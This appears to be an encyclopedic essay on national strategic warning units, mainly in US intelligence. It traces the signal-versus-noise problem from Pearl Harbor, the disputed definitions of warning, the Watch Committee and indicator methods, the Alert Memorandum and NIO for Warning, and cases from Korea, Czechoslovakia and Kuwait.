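# Standing strategic warning units in national intelligence

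## What strategic warning is and who has been charged with it

A strategic warning unit is a standing body within a government's intelligence services whose main or only task is to anticipate surprises and alert the country's leaders in time. The United States has kept such units, under various names, since 1950. In the 1970s, Israel's military intelligence created a similar section, whose job is to argue against the service's main assessment. These bodies are small compared with the agencies around them, which employ thousands of people to report on particular countries and subjects. The events they watch for, such as a surprise attack or the fall of an allied government, may happen once in a decade or not at all, so a warning unit can work for years with very few visible results.

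### Pearl Harbor, signals and noise

Most thinking about warning starts from 7 December 1941, when Japanese carrier aircraft made a surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. In 1962 Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, published the classic study of how that could happen, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. The Pentagon at first classified the manuscript, which meant she could not read her own research, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019).

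Wohlstetter argued that the United States had the relevant information, but that it was buried under "a plethora of irrelevant" material (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). She borrowed two terms from communications engineering. A signal is a piece of information that points to the coming event, and noise is the surrounding information that points elsewhere or nowhere. In 1941 much of the noise was credible evidence. According to the summary in Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, there were signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, while the pieces that pointed to Hawaii were scattered over several agencies, where bureaucracy slowed some and secrecy rules held back others. Signals are easy to tell from noise after the event, but Wohlstetter found that messages that later looked like unmistakable warnings had been ambiguous beforehand, and a few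 did not even fit an attack on Hawaii.

Thirty years later, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992) went further. This review of US warning, by a task force for the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), the head of US intelligence until 2005, drew on 47 expert witnesses. It concluded that no major warning failure in five decades had come from a simple shortage of information. That is probably too strong. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo allows that slow or inadequate collection seems to explain some failures. She points out that the reconnaissance available at Pearl Harbor could have averted the disaster if commanders had used all of it to search for the Japanese task force. But she attributes such gaps to a poor assessment of the threat, which leaves the means of collection unused. Her account improves on Wohlstetter's by showing that what a government knows depends partly on the threats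 it already fears.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling listed ingredients of surprise that have little to do with spying. The list, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), includes contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" and people's inability to act until they are sure the occasion calls for it, by which time it is usually too late. Neglected contingencies are a reason to assign someone to watch for them. Hesitation is harder to address, because it affects the people a warning unit reports to.

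### The working vocabulary

Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat early enough for leaders to change policy or prepare. Tactical warning is notice that a specific attack is under way or about to begin. Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst in the US Defense Department, writes that tactical warning leaves almost no time for a commander to move forces, let alone for a president to settle a policy, whereas strategic warning may allow a country to avert the danger altogether. People who have had no strategic warning may also ignore or misread tactical warning. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, an army radar station on Oahu picked up the approaching aircraft, and the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

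A line analyst covers a country or subject and writes the regular reporting on it. A national estimate is the agencies' joint judgement on a large question, such as another country's military plans. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* quotes Senator Frank Church, then one of the harshest critics of US intelligence, calling these estimates "building blocks of national security policy". Warning analysts draw on both regular reporting and national estimates. They also keep lists of indicators, which are observable steps that an adversary would probably take before a feared event.

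The DCI Task Force found that warning analysts used the same logic and data as line analysts. Warning analysts were more likely to spot threatening developments, however, because they had set out to look for them and most of their colleagues had not.

### Definitions that do not agree

The agencies have never settled what counts as warning. *Strategic Warning* (1975), a CIA memorandum on the state of a warning directive the agencies were drafting that January, reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to change the list of countries in the definition.

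Four years later Stansfield Turner, then Director of Central Intelligence, issued a broader text, the directive *National Intelligence Warning* (1979). It defines warning as the measures and information the agencies use to keep foreign events of major importance to US security from surprising the President, the National Security Council and the armed forces. Warning in this sense "includes strategic, but not tactical warning". The directive defines strategic warning more narrowly, as intelligence about the threat of hostilities against the United States, or hostilities that may involve its forces, received at any time before they begin. Tactical warning is notice that the enemy has already started hostilities, and it may arrive at any time between the launch of an attack and its impact. A coup in a friendly country could well be important enough to call for warning under the directive, but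 it would fit neither the strategic nor the tactical category unless it threatened to involve US forces.

Washington had designed its warning system to detect a Soviet attack, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The task force wanted warning to cover economic competition, energy and the environment, at least eventually. Robert Gates, the DCI who had commissioned its report, wanted a narrower scope. In his memorandum *Warning* (17 July 1992), he wrote that to warn is "to sound an alarm", which conveys urgency and implies that policymakers may have to act. He considered informing them, or improving their understanding of an issue, a separate function. He included anything that might involve US forces, from an embassy evacuation upwards, and sudden setbacks to US policy such as coups, wars between other countries and surges of refugees. He limited warning to developments no more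 than six months ahead.

Johnathan Proctor, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University who had taught warning to defence analysts, collected definitions like these and found them inconsistent. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor 2023) cites one from the scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, which places strategic warning at six months to two years before the event. This conflicts with Gates's memorandum. A threat five months away fell within the scope of Gates's warning system but is too close for strategic warning as Gentry and Gordon define it, while a threat a year away fits their definition but fell outside Gates's system.

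Proctor proposes dropping fixed time spans and the strategic–tactical division from the definition, though his proposal has no official standing. He instead defines warning both as a mission and as a communication. The mission is the process by which intelligence agencies identify, characterise, monitor and persuasively communicate threats, with enough time for a response that reduces surprise and its effects. The communication is an explicit message about a potentially adverse change in the threat environment, meant to convince decision-makers of the threat's nature and prompt an informed decision. Whether a warning is timely depends on how fast the threat develops and when the people responding to it have to decide. No fixed period fits every case, because an army may take months to prepare an attack, while a new technology may call for budget decisions years in advance.

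The definition matters because, Proctor argues, offices use definitions to claim responsibilities or to avoid inconvenient work. If strategic warning begins at six months, the office that handles it can dismiss a threat expected in four, and two offices can both miss a threat as it develops from a long-term concern into a crisis. Jack Davis (2002), a veteran CIA analyst, defined strategic warning as perceiving, and telling policy officials about, important changes in the level or character of a threat that require a fresh look at the country's readiness. He put Pearl Harbor first on his list of failures. A writer in Small Wars Journal, applying a 2003 CIA definition, classed both Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as tactical surprises, on the ground that Washington had long known of Japan's designs on the Pacific. If a strategic warning unit had existed in 1941, whether investigators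 blamed it for Pearl Harbor would have depended on which definition they used.

Responsibility for warning has been defined just as loosely. In 1979 the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) made every intelligence organisation and all its personnel responsible for detecting developments that required warning, and in the same directive formally established an officer to specialise in warning. The CIA's *Warning Course* (1983) taught that responsibility now lay with every agency rather than with a single analytical body. By 1992 the task force could find nobody below the DCI who was responsible for the system as a whole. This is close to the situation Schelling had described, in which everyone assumes that somebody else is on watch.

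### When a warning counts as given

Later writers on warning often quote a rule from Grabo's textbook for analysts. In the version Proctor cites, warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. By this rule, an analyst who reaches the right conclusion but only files it has not warned anyone, and neither has an agency whose warning appears deep in a daily digest that the president's staff skimmed. Grabo's 1987 monograph added that the decision-maker must have enough confidence in those who warn him to act. She thought this, above all, separates warning from most other intelligence work.

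The rule is demanding, since it makes a unit's success depend on whether it convinces someone else. It is also in tension with the principle that US intelligence officers do not prescribe policy, because a warning forceful enough to convince comes close to a recommendation. Proctor asks, without answering, whether an agency has successfully warned if the leader listens and decides to wait. Henry Kissinger, the former US National Security Advisor, reputedly said, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

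Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, of the Norwegian Intelligence School, shift some of that burden back to the leaders. Their 2024 casebook contains 16 short studies, ranging from a Russian cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid to the COVID-19 pandemic. Proctor (2025) explains in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* that the casebook treats warning as a joint effort between intelligence and policy, and sorts failures by which partner is at fault. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect or communicate the threat, while in a Type B failure, the service does both but the leaders do not act.

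Proctor finds some of the cases hard to place, and Grabo's axiom suggests one reason. Suppose an agency prints a warning in the middle of a routine report and the minister reads past it. The leaders failed to act if the case is judged by the agency's files, but under Grabo's axiom there was no warning and the failure was the agency's. Each side has an interest in the reading that clears it. Several of the casebook's contributors recommend issuing warnings as separate documents rather than embedding them in ordinary reporting, which would at least make it easier to establish afterwards whether anyone had given a warning.

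The casebook also offers evidence on whether early, general warning is worth having. The political scientist Erik Dahl has argued that detailed tactical warning is what usually prevents attacks, even though leaders may say they want more strategic warning, and Proctor finds nothing in the 16 cases to contradict him. But strategic warning was useful in one of them, the Bergen AS case. General warnings about hostile business acquisitions could not have named the company or the buyer, but they led to a legal framework for stopping such acquisitions before a specific case arose. When specific warnings came that a Russian buyer was after critical technology, the authorities therefore had the means to intervene.

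### The bodies and their dates

Governments have assigned strategic warning to several kinds of body. Some watch for threats directly. Others try to keep the rest of the intelligence service from accepting one view too easily. A red cell, for example, is a small group told to challenge prevailing judgements or to reason as an adversary would.

| Body | Years | What it did or does |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee, with its staff, the National Indications Center (from 1954) | 1950–1975 | US interagency committee that met weekly to review signs of hostile action |
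| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Created after the October 1973 war | Argues against the main assessment of Israeli military intelligence |
| Strategic Warning Staff | 1975 to the early 1980s | Smaller US research staff that followed the National Indications Center |
| National Intelligence Officer (NIO) for Warning | 1978–2011 | Senior US official responsible for warning across all agencies |
| CIA Red Cell | Created in September 2001 | Challenges prevailing judgements and explores unlikely threats |
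| US Defense Warning Network | 2012 to at least 2025 | Links warning work across the US defence organisations |

The American entries follow one another closely. The Watch Committee ended in the same year that the Director of Central Intelligence's directive *Strategic Warning* (1975) took effect, and the defence network dates from the year after the NIO for Warning disappeared. The US government has evidently continued to want the function but lost patience with each body that performed it. The 1992 task force had already written that every bureaucratic solution up to then had failed to last.

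Part of the trouble is that successful warnings are nearly invisible. A government can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster, and, as Grabo observes, "a non-event attracts no attention". Davis adds that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of the strategic warnings that worked. The record instead accumulates unconfirmed alarms, which are warnings that the event did not follow. Some are false alarms. Others prompted a response that averted the event, or concern an event still to come, and the official who receives them often cannot tell which is which. Yet Grabo's axiom requires that official to trust the people who warn him. Can a body charged only with anticipating surprise keep that trust, and the influence that depends on it, through long periods when nothing confirms its alarms?

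## War indicators and the Watch Committee, 1950 to 1975

American strategic warning began with lists of war indicators. After communists seized power in Prague in February 1948, British and American analysts started looking for signs that the Red Army would move on Berlin next. The British drew up a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and shared it with Washington, where officials produced a much longer one of 112 items. London then cut the American list to 81. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a history of these exchanges, repeats a possibly apocryphal story that President Truman, faced with competing reports that year, asked who was keeping track of all these indications. From 1950 to 1975 that job belonged to the Watch Committee, a group of senior officers that met every week to review the evidence.

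### From a list to a judgement

The method depends on distinguishing indicators from indications. An indicator is a listed step that an adversary might take to prepare for war. An indication, as Thomas Patton explained to fellow intelligence officers in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, is evidence that the adversary is taking or has taken one of these steps. For example, if the list includes the closure of Moscow subway stations, a diplomat who finds a station shut has found an indication.

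Euan Davis gives a short example in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, a later article of the same kind. The imaginary state of Great Frusina makes threatening demands on its small neighbour Outer Riding, which has a defence pact with the United States. Most analysts ask about Frusinian politics or count the army units near the border, but the warning analyst asks whether the quarrel could be cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and looks at different facts. The observations below are from Davis, who explains the reasoning only for the last one.

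| Observation in Great Frusina | If it only means to bully or invade Outer Riding | If it is preparing to attack the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Army units exercise near the border | Expected | Possible, as cover |
| Unusual numbers of submarines leave their normal waters | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Heavy bombers go to higher readiness | Possible, but more than the task needs | Expected |
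| Museums crate their art and move it out of the capital | Pointless against Outer Riding, which cannot bomb the capital | A precaution against retaliation |

Analysts compile such a list for a real country from three kinds of knowledge, according to *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the published version of Grabo's textbook from the early 1970s. The first is logic and long precedent, since any army has to supply its troops, alert or move them, and give an order. The other two are the country's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo found crises that ended in fighting the most instructive, because when a crisis fades away, nobody can be sure how many of the steps analysts observed were preparations for war.

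The entries then need ranking by how well each one separates an attack from an exercise or a bluff. Patton looked for steps so urgent and costly that a government would take them only, or mostly, after deciding to fight. He did this by judgement, but the quantity he was after can be written as a ratio:

P(sign appears, given a coming attack) ÷ P(sign appears, given no attack)

Suppose troops gather at the border before 90 per cent of attacks and during 60 per cent of exercises. The ratio is 1.5, so seeing the troops raises the odds of an attack by only half. If authorities empty the museums before 30 per cent of attacks and during 1 per cent of exercises, emptied museums multiply the odds by 30, even though most attacks happen without that sign. Grabo's 1987 monograph recommends Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating odds with such ratios, because it makes analysts weigh each item separately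 instead of discounting the ones they dislike. Attacks are rare enough, though, that even a strong sign will often appear when no attack follows.

The ratios are also hard to know. Outer Riding has an American guarantee, so a Frusinian government planning only a local invasion might still hide its paintings from American bombers. This makes the museum sign weaker than it looks. Patton had heard proposals for an electronic device that would store weighted reports and return a "temperature" reading. He was wary because the reports were uncertain and the weights would be even less certain.

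Patton's lists also grouped indicators by time, from long-range military programmes down to steps taken just before an attack. Later analysts mostly gave up this grouping. Grabo uses the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 to explain why. Some of the units that invaded had deployed to the border on 7 and 8 May. On 9 May one regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition, which its commanders later withdrew. An analyst who took these as the last steps before an attack would have expected the invasion more than three months too early.

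Patton wanted each group of observers to have its own indicator list. American embassy staff in Moscow would watch for closed subway stations and fire stations with no engines, which might confirm that civil defence preparations had reached a late stage. Rail travellers would have a list of things visible from a train window. Grabo doubted that such lists helped much in practice. She wrote that the collector in the field saw the indicator list as one more document to keep in the safe. When something ominous began to happen, she argued, he needed to be told exactly what to look for and where, and to be relieved of his routine requests.

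Analysts then compare the incoming reports with the normal level, which changes over time. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet Union had no year-round surface squadron in the Mediterranean. Soon afterwards it always had one, and Euan Davis noted that what had been abnormal one year was normal the next. Grabo also pointed out that the agencies regularly judged the situation abroad to be normal and were usually right, because it was normal about 95 per cent of the time. They would have had much the same record with no current information. A warning unit's record of correctly reporting a normal situation is therefore poor evidence that it would notice an abnormal one.

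Her own remedy was to keep a laborious chronology of every anomaly, rumour and confirmed move, entered by the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived, so that a pattern could emerge from events that had seemed unrelated. Warning analysts also generalised sooner than their colleagues. A conventional military analyst waited to identify a unit before accepting that it had moved, whereas a warning analyst who saw two units mobilising assumed that others probably were too. Under the conventional standard, analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments, which had arrived in the winter of 1964–65, were in South Vietnam.

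The sequence, which the 9/11 Commission would later recommend in a similar form for terrorism, ends with a written judgement. Grabo insisted that ticking items off a list had never produced a warning and never would. Patton described warnings as progressing from a general statement of unease, to a contingent warning that hostilities may be imminent if certain further things happen, to an unconditional warning. If Great Frusina had troops on the border and a few extra submarines at sea, a sensible warning would be contingent and would name the bombers and the museums as the things to check next.

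### The weekly watch

The agencies argued for several years over setting up an organisation to do this. In early 1949 the State Department suggested an interdepartmental watch committee, but the CIA resisted because it considered the task its own. Late that year the agencies agreed on a looser arrangement in which each would name two "Check List officers" to follow the evidence on the listed indicators and meet informally. By January 1950 the Army had decided that this was not enough. Officials were still negotiating a charter for a Watch Committee when North Korea invaded the South in June. In the autumn the agencies merged their committee with one that the Army ran, and the new Watch Committee took on a weekly report on signs of hostile Soviet or communist intentions.

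The Watch Committee acquired a permanent staff, the National Indications Center, in 1954. The National Security Council also ordered that the Committee be told about significant American military and diplomatic moves. CIA officials had argued that without this information watchers would issue false warnings, since a Soviet alert might be a reaction to an American one.

According to Patton, the Deputy Director of Central Intelligence chaired the Committee, and its members were generals or senior colonels from the main intelligence agencies. The Center had a staff of 25, consisting of colonels, naval captains or officers of equivalent level from each agency and their support personnel, and a duty officer was there around the clock. From Friday to Monday noon, the Center and the agencies screened incoming information, and on Monday afternoon the Center sent out a preliminary agenda. Each agency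 held its own "pre-watch" meeting on Tuesday. The Committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting.

On Wednesday afternoon the Committee's members checked the conclusions with the heads of their agencies, who sat together as the US Intelligence Board, and the conclusions went out as the Board's view. On Thursday the Board's members and the desk analysts in all the major agencies commented on the draft of the supporting evidence, the Center revised it, and the Board approved it. The printed report appeared on Friday morning, and the cycle started again. In an emergency, a conclusion sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the Committee's members were called to meet.

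A sentence that every agency has to accept tends to be only as strong as the most doubtful agency will allow. Critics complained of this as the "least common denominator." U.S. Army's *The Watch Committee* (1962), a briefing paper prepared for the Board's discussion of the Center, contains an example. The CIA was thinking of reminding policymakers that a warning might state only that Soviet actions, "among other possibilities, could mean" an intention to start hostilities. That statement would be true in most weeks of the Cold War and gives a president very little to act on.

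The usual remedy for forced agreement is to let a dissenting agency add a footnote. Grabo, the Committee's senior researcher and writer, thought this did not address the problem. In her experience, the people who were right in a crisis tended to be a minority within every agency, so no agency held their view and none would write the footnote.

Patton saw a benefit in the same procedure. He admitted that officers who do nothing but look for indications become "enthusiasts, if not zealots", and he relied on joint discussion to keep them from raising false alarms. He also thought the procedure had reduced the number of panics that began outside intelligence circles, when officials read a single report without context. Both he and Grabo are describing their own workplace, and neither gives a count of alarms raised or suppressed. But their accounts are compatible, since wide agreement protected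 the Committee from embarrassing false alarms by softening its warnings, including the true ones.

An early critic, J. Patrick Coyne, argued in a memorandum in the U.S. Army paper that Watch Reports should show significant differences of view, citing the building of the Berlin Wall and a coup in Syria, both in 1961. He also thought the Center had never had enough staff, and wanted the Board to consider abolishing it and giving its work to a centre in the new Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The officers who drafted the reply defended the Center as properly organised and effective, conceding only that it could use a few more people and faster communications. Their defence is supported on Berlin by Grabo, who is usually quick to find neglected evidence. She says that analysts studied the indications carefully and that these pointed to the closing of the border around Berlin, not the line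 through the middle of the city. Printing more dissent might therefore have made no difference in that case.

### Korea, 1950

No chartered Watch Committee existed when North Korea attacked in June 1950. There were Check List officers, but their list covered Soviet preparations for war. Euan Davis writes that warnings came repeatedly in the year before the invasion, and that each earlier burst of North Korean activity near the border had turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. By June the signs looked like a series of unconfirmed alarms, and he asks how anyone was supposed to tell the last one from the rest.

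The Chinese intervention that October and November was a different sort of failure, because American forces were already fighting in Korea and a new Committee was being formed or had just started work. Davis says there was considerable warning that China might intervene. The common interpretation was that Beijing was bluffing to restrain the United States diplomatically. According to Grabo, the delay before the main Chinese counteroffensive encouraged the belief that it would never come.

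Grabo maintains that analysts using the indicator method forecast both attacks correctly. She tells of a newcomer to intelligence who heard this and replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. Her claim is about individual analysts, not what any committee put in writing, and she had spent her career defending the method. The newcomer's objection is fair by her own rule that a warning counts only once it has reached the policymaker. The failure did not harm the warning effort, which expanded rapidly within weeks of the North Korean attack.

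### Czechoslovakia, 1968

By 1968 the warning system had been running for well over a decade, so the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia is a fairer test. Alexander Dubček, who became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party that January, had loosened censorship and party control, and Moscow feared that the reforms would spread. Analysts saw many warning signs. The CIA (2009) overview of the crisis describes Soviet troops in Poland moving towards Czechoslovakia on 9 May, which the agency interpreted as sabre-rattling. From June a series of exercises disguised the build-up. The most worrying, a supply exercise that began on 23 July, recalled reservists, took transport from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine. Most of the Soviet troops inside Czechoslovakia left at the end of July, but Western observers noticed that the signs marking the military routes into the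 country were still up.

In early August the CIA's Office of Strategic Research concluded that the Soviet high command had finished sufficient preparations for an intervention if the political leadership wanted one. The official warning was almost the same. According to Euan Davis, "the warning machinery" believed several weeks before the invasion that the Soviets were militarily ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary. This was a conditional statement about capability, the middle stage of Patton's progression, and the Committee does not seem to have gone further.

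The evidence then became more reassuring. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the beginning of August and issued a bland statement of solidarity. On 10 August Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, told President Johnson that the crisis had eased but was not over. Many analysts still expected restraint, and Davis recalls some arguing strongly that world opinion would deter Moscow. A reconnaissance satellite was overhead, but its film, which came back only after the invasion, showed packed airfields and military vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones.

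On 20 August Helms learned from a news agency report that the Soviet leadership had been called back to Moscow in the middle of the holidays. He and two senior colleagues concluded from this and the military alert that an invasion was probably about to begin. Helms told Johnson in person, but the president rejected the conclusion. Johnson knew, as Helms did not, that the two governments were to announce talks on limiting strategic arms the next day, and he assumed the Moscow meeting was about the talks. The invasion began that night. The 1954 rule had rested on the idea that knowledge of American policy makes warning more accurate, but in this case that knowledge misled Johnson.

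Opinions differ on whether this was a failure. The CIA overview, which is the agency's assessment of its own work, argues that Johnson could hardly have had more warning and notes that nobody withdrew the summer's assessments. Grabo counts 1968 among the cases where there were plenty of indications but too many people would not believe them. Cryptologic Almanac's *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, an in-house history from the National Security Agency (NSA), blames the lack of a formal warning report on a reporting system that had not yet evolved. This presumably refers to the defence agencies' own alerts, since the Watch Committee had been reporting every week for years. The NSA history also says that Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, was convinced an invasion was coming but could not say when.

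Much of the disagreement is about whether a report that forces are ready to invade counts as a warning. If the CIA is right that the Soviet leaders decided only on 18 August, no one could have reported the decision in July. Patton had already written that in a local crisis the build-up may be as complete as it will ever be before anyone has made the political decision, and that indicators are then of little further help to the analyst. Indicators could still have kept officials alert through the quiet weeks of 1968, but the record on this is poor. Time's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a news report from after the invasion, reported that the American ambassador to Moscow was on holiday in Venice, a trip he had put off earlier because of the tension over Prague.

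### The reorganisation of 3 March 1975

The Committee lasted more than six years after the invasion. According to CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), studies had criticised it on and off for most of its life, and it "had never really changed its way of doing business". The last round started in late 1972 with a study of how the formal warning system related to analysts' routine warnings. The CIA followed with a critical report in 1974. Officers who had taken part in the Committee wanted narrower priorities, with more attention to direct threats from the Soviet Union and China. They also wanted a group to oversee the staff, and they wanted the staff moved closer to the analysts and communications it depended on. They valued the warning function as a discipline that prodded other offices to keep looking for signs of attack, and did not want to abolish it. The 1975 memorandum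 mentions no complaint about too many alarms.

On 18 February 1975 the agencies agreed to replace the Watch Committee and the National Indications Center, and the change took effect on 3 March. Their replacements were a Special Assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence for Strategic Warning, who was a general from the DIA, and a Strategic Warning Staff under him, led by a CIA officer. DIA's *Establishment of Strategic Warning Staff* placed the new group alongside the military's intelligence centre in the Pentagon. Coyne had suggested a similar arrangement in 1962, but the Center's defenders turned it down.

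The Staff had places for ten analysts, two each from the CIA, the DIA and the National Security Agency and one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department. It would publish monthly instead of weekly. It would still ask the agencies for contributions, but it could put forward its own interpretation and record any major disagreement. The CIA memorandum predicted that this would end the practice of publishing only what all the agencies could agree on. The Staff could also issue a strategic warning notice, which normally went to the Director, who would pass it on. If time was short, the Special Assistant could send it straight to the President.

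The Staff was now free to disagree with every agency in Washington, but it covered a narrower subject. The 1975 rules defined strategic warning as the earliest possible warning that the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea was considering military action beyond its borders, or was using its forces abroad in ways that might lead to a confrontation with the United States. The old Committee had at times followed Laos, Cuba, the border between China and India, and the Middle East, on the theory that communist states might exploit trouble there. Under the new definition, the Staff would not have covered an attack like the one Egypt and Syria had made on Israel 17 months earlier unless one of the listed powers became involved. The Staff itself faded by the early 1980s.

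## How a warning reaches a decision-maker

From March 1975 the Strategic Warning Staff watched for military action by the Soviet Union and its allies, China and North Korea. Warnings about the rest of the world went out separately in a short document called the Alert Memorandum, which the DCI sent to senior officials when he thought a foreign crisis might be coming. From 1978 the National Intelligence Officer (NIO) for Warning advised him on when to send one. In July 1990 the NIO correctly warned that Iraq would probably use force against Kuwait, but the officials he was trying to reach thought Iraq was bluffing.

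### The Alert Memorandum

In August 1974 Henry Kissinger complained to a National Security Council committee that after every crisis officials could read the intelligence that had been available, but too often it had not reached him or the President beforehand. India had surprised Washington with a nuclear test that May, and Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel the previous October. Marchio's history of the analytic reforms of the 1970s, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), describes what followed. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested at the same meeting that the agencies might need an "Intelligence Alert Memorandum". He later admitted to the committee that the agencies could usually show after a crisis that they had forecast it somewhere, but had "generally assumed no responsibility to warn". His staff adopted a principle much like Grabo's, that senior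 officials "are not warned unless they are told they are being warned".

When the Director of Central Intelligence proposed the remedy to the other agencies, he pointed out that it needed no new mechanism, staff or money. They endorsed it on 12 September 1974.

An article in *Cryptologic Spectrum*, the National Security Agency's in-house journal, describes the procedure around 1980. Any agency could propose a warning memorandum, but in practice the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) did so, through one of his national intelligence officers, senior specialists who each covered a region or subject. The officer for the region drafted the memorandum and cleared it with his counterparts in the other agencies. If time was short, the DCI could let him shorten or skip this step, but the memorandum then had to state how fully it had been cleared. Meanwhile, the CIA's operations centre called a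 conference of the agencies' watch officers to tell them an alert was coming. The finished memorandum gave the specific intelligence, its possible consequences for the United States, and what the agencies were doing to collect more. An agency could add a dissent, but hardly any did. Because the aim was to warn rather than predict, a memorandum could cover a serious event even if it was unlikely.

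Colby issued 15 of these memoranda in the first year, and his staff then interviewed people who had written or received them. Aides to General Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that he read every one himself. They said the memoranda seldom if ever contained anything new to him but did focus his attention on one trouble spot. The aides thought this effect would soon wear off if he received many more. The staff concluded that the system worked and that Colby had not overused it. The only case in which he might have used it too little was the seizure of the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* in May 1975.

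The agencies issued 24 of the memoranda in two years, then none between early August 1976 and late November 1978. Marchio attributes this to the departure of the people who had pushed for the reform, a quick succession of DCIs, and congressional inquiries that took up everyone's energy. Nobody appears to have decided to end the practice. It had depended on a DCI who wanted it, and the post of Special Assistant for Strategic Warning, whose holder was the one official who might have noticed the lapse, had also gone dormant.

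### A senior officer with a staff of two

In August 1978 the staff of the House intelligence committee urged the DCI, Stansfield Turner, to put someone in charge of warning. Two months later Turner created the post of NIO for Warning and gave it to Richard Lehman, a senior CIA officer who had worked on the earlier reforms. Lehman revived the Alert Memorandum within weeks.

Under Turner's 1979 directive, the NIO for Warning looked for competing interpretations among the agencies and judged whether any called for an alarm. He then recommended a warning to the DCI or the deputy director, who could send it to the President and the National Security Council. When there was no time for that, he could warn the President and the Council directly, informing the DCI and the agencies at the same time. He also supervised the Strategic Warning Staff, chaired an interagency working group and advised on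 what to collect. But he was to rely on existing organisations as far as possible, and the regional NIOs remained responsible for the substance of warning in their own fields, which they had to review at least once a month.

The NIO for Warning could therefore reach the President in an emergency, but he had very few people to help him find something worth reporting. *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (CIA, 6 January 1981), a memorandum that Lehman's former office circulated to the other agencies, describes the shortage. In February 1979 the NIO had offered Turner six options, ranging from a Staff of 20 professionals issuing a daily report to no Staff. Turner chose to move two professionals and a clerk from the Staff to the NIO's own office, but almost two years later nobody had moved them. The NIO had two professionals to follow the whole world, while the Staff had places for twelve.

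The Staff still concentrated on the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, and some colleagues described the strategic warning analysts as sitting around waiting for World War III. But 24 of the 31 Alert Memoranda issued since the creation of the post concerned places where the Staff had done little or no work. The revived memoranda covered Iran, Pakistan, Nicaragua and El Salvador, among other subjects. Distance made matters worse. The Staff worked in the Pentagon and the NIOs at CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia, so they communicated by telephone and shuttle bus.

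The office that wrote the memorandum stood to gain from its recommendation to abolish the Staff and give the NIO six officers at Langley. A count of memoranda is also a poor measure of where warning matters most, because one missed Soviet attack would have mattered more than all 31. The Staff had also been active, following China's war with Vietnam, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Still, the failed transfer is significant because the DCI, the highest authority in American intelligence, had decided to transfer three people and the agencies had not done it.

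In October 1982 a revised directive replaced the Strategic Warning Staff with a National Warning Staff that worked for the NIO. By then the agencies had issued accurate Alert Memoranda on Afghanistan, the Polish crisis and the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war, according to the scholar Philip Davies, whom Marchio cites.

### Kuwait, 1990

By the summer of 1990 Iraq was desperate for higher oil prices after its long war with Iran, and Saddam Hussein was accusing Kuwait of pumping too much. He condemned Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in a speech on 17 July, the same day the first unconfirmed reports arrived of troops gathering in southern Iraq. Less than a year earlier, American agencies had told President George H. W. Bush that Iraq would leave its neighbours alone for at least two or three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn't Know*.

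On 25 July Charles Allen, the NIO for Warning and a CIA officer since 1958, issued a "warning of war" memorandum. SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen* quotes a 2002 description of it by the scholar Richard Russell. Allen wrote that Iraq was nearly able to attack with a corps, a formation of several divisions, which would be enough to occupy much of Kuwait. He put the chance of some military operation, whether a raid, the seizure of an oil field or a full invasion, at better than 60 per cent.

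Allen gave his own account to Dennis Mitzel, an Air Force officer, in a telephone interview in November 1996. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997) agrees with Russell that Allen had reached his conclusion a week before the invasion, but it reports a firmer judgement. In Mitzel's account, Allen expected an invasion, and he told Mitzel that the build-up was "much more than was necessary" for taking Kuwait's share of the Rumaylah oil field. Mitzel reports no percentage, so the 60 per cent figure depends on Russell. The wording Russell describes is probably the better guide to what officials received in July, because people who turn out to be right tend to remember having been surer than they were.

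Like Allen, a senior DIA officer for the Middle East raised the alarm. The officer sent the agency's director repeated warnings, while the agency's regular publications were much less alarmed in tone. A DIA chronology republished by the Federation of American Scientists shows the contrast.

| Date in 1990 | Warnings from individual officers | DIA's regular reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | DIA's Middle East officer writes that the activity near the border is "not a rehearsal" | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force, though small incursions are possible |
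| 25 July | Allen issues his memorandum, and a DIA analyst tells senators that the indicators of an invasion have already appeared | Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but is unlikely to use military pressure |
| 27 July | The Middle East officer and colleagues tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq is going to invade | Tensions are subsiding |
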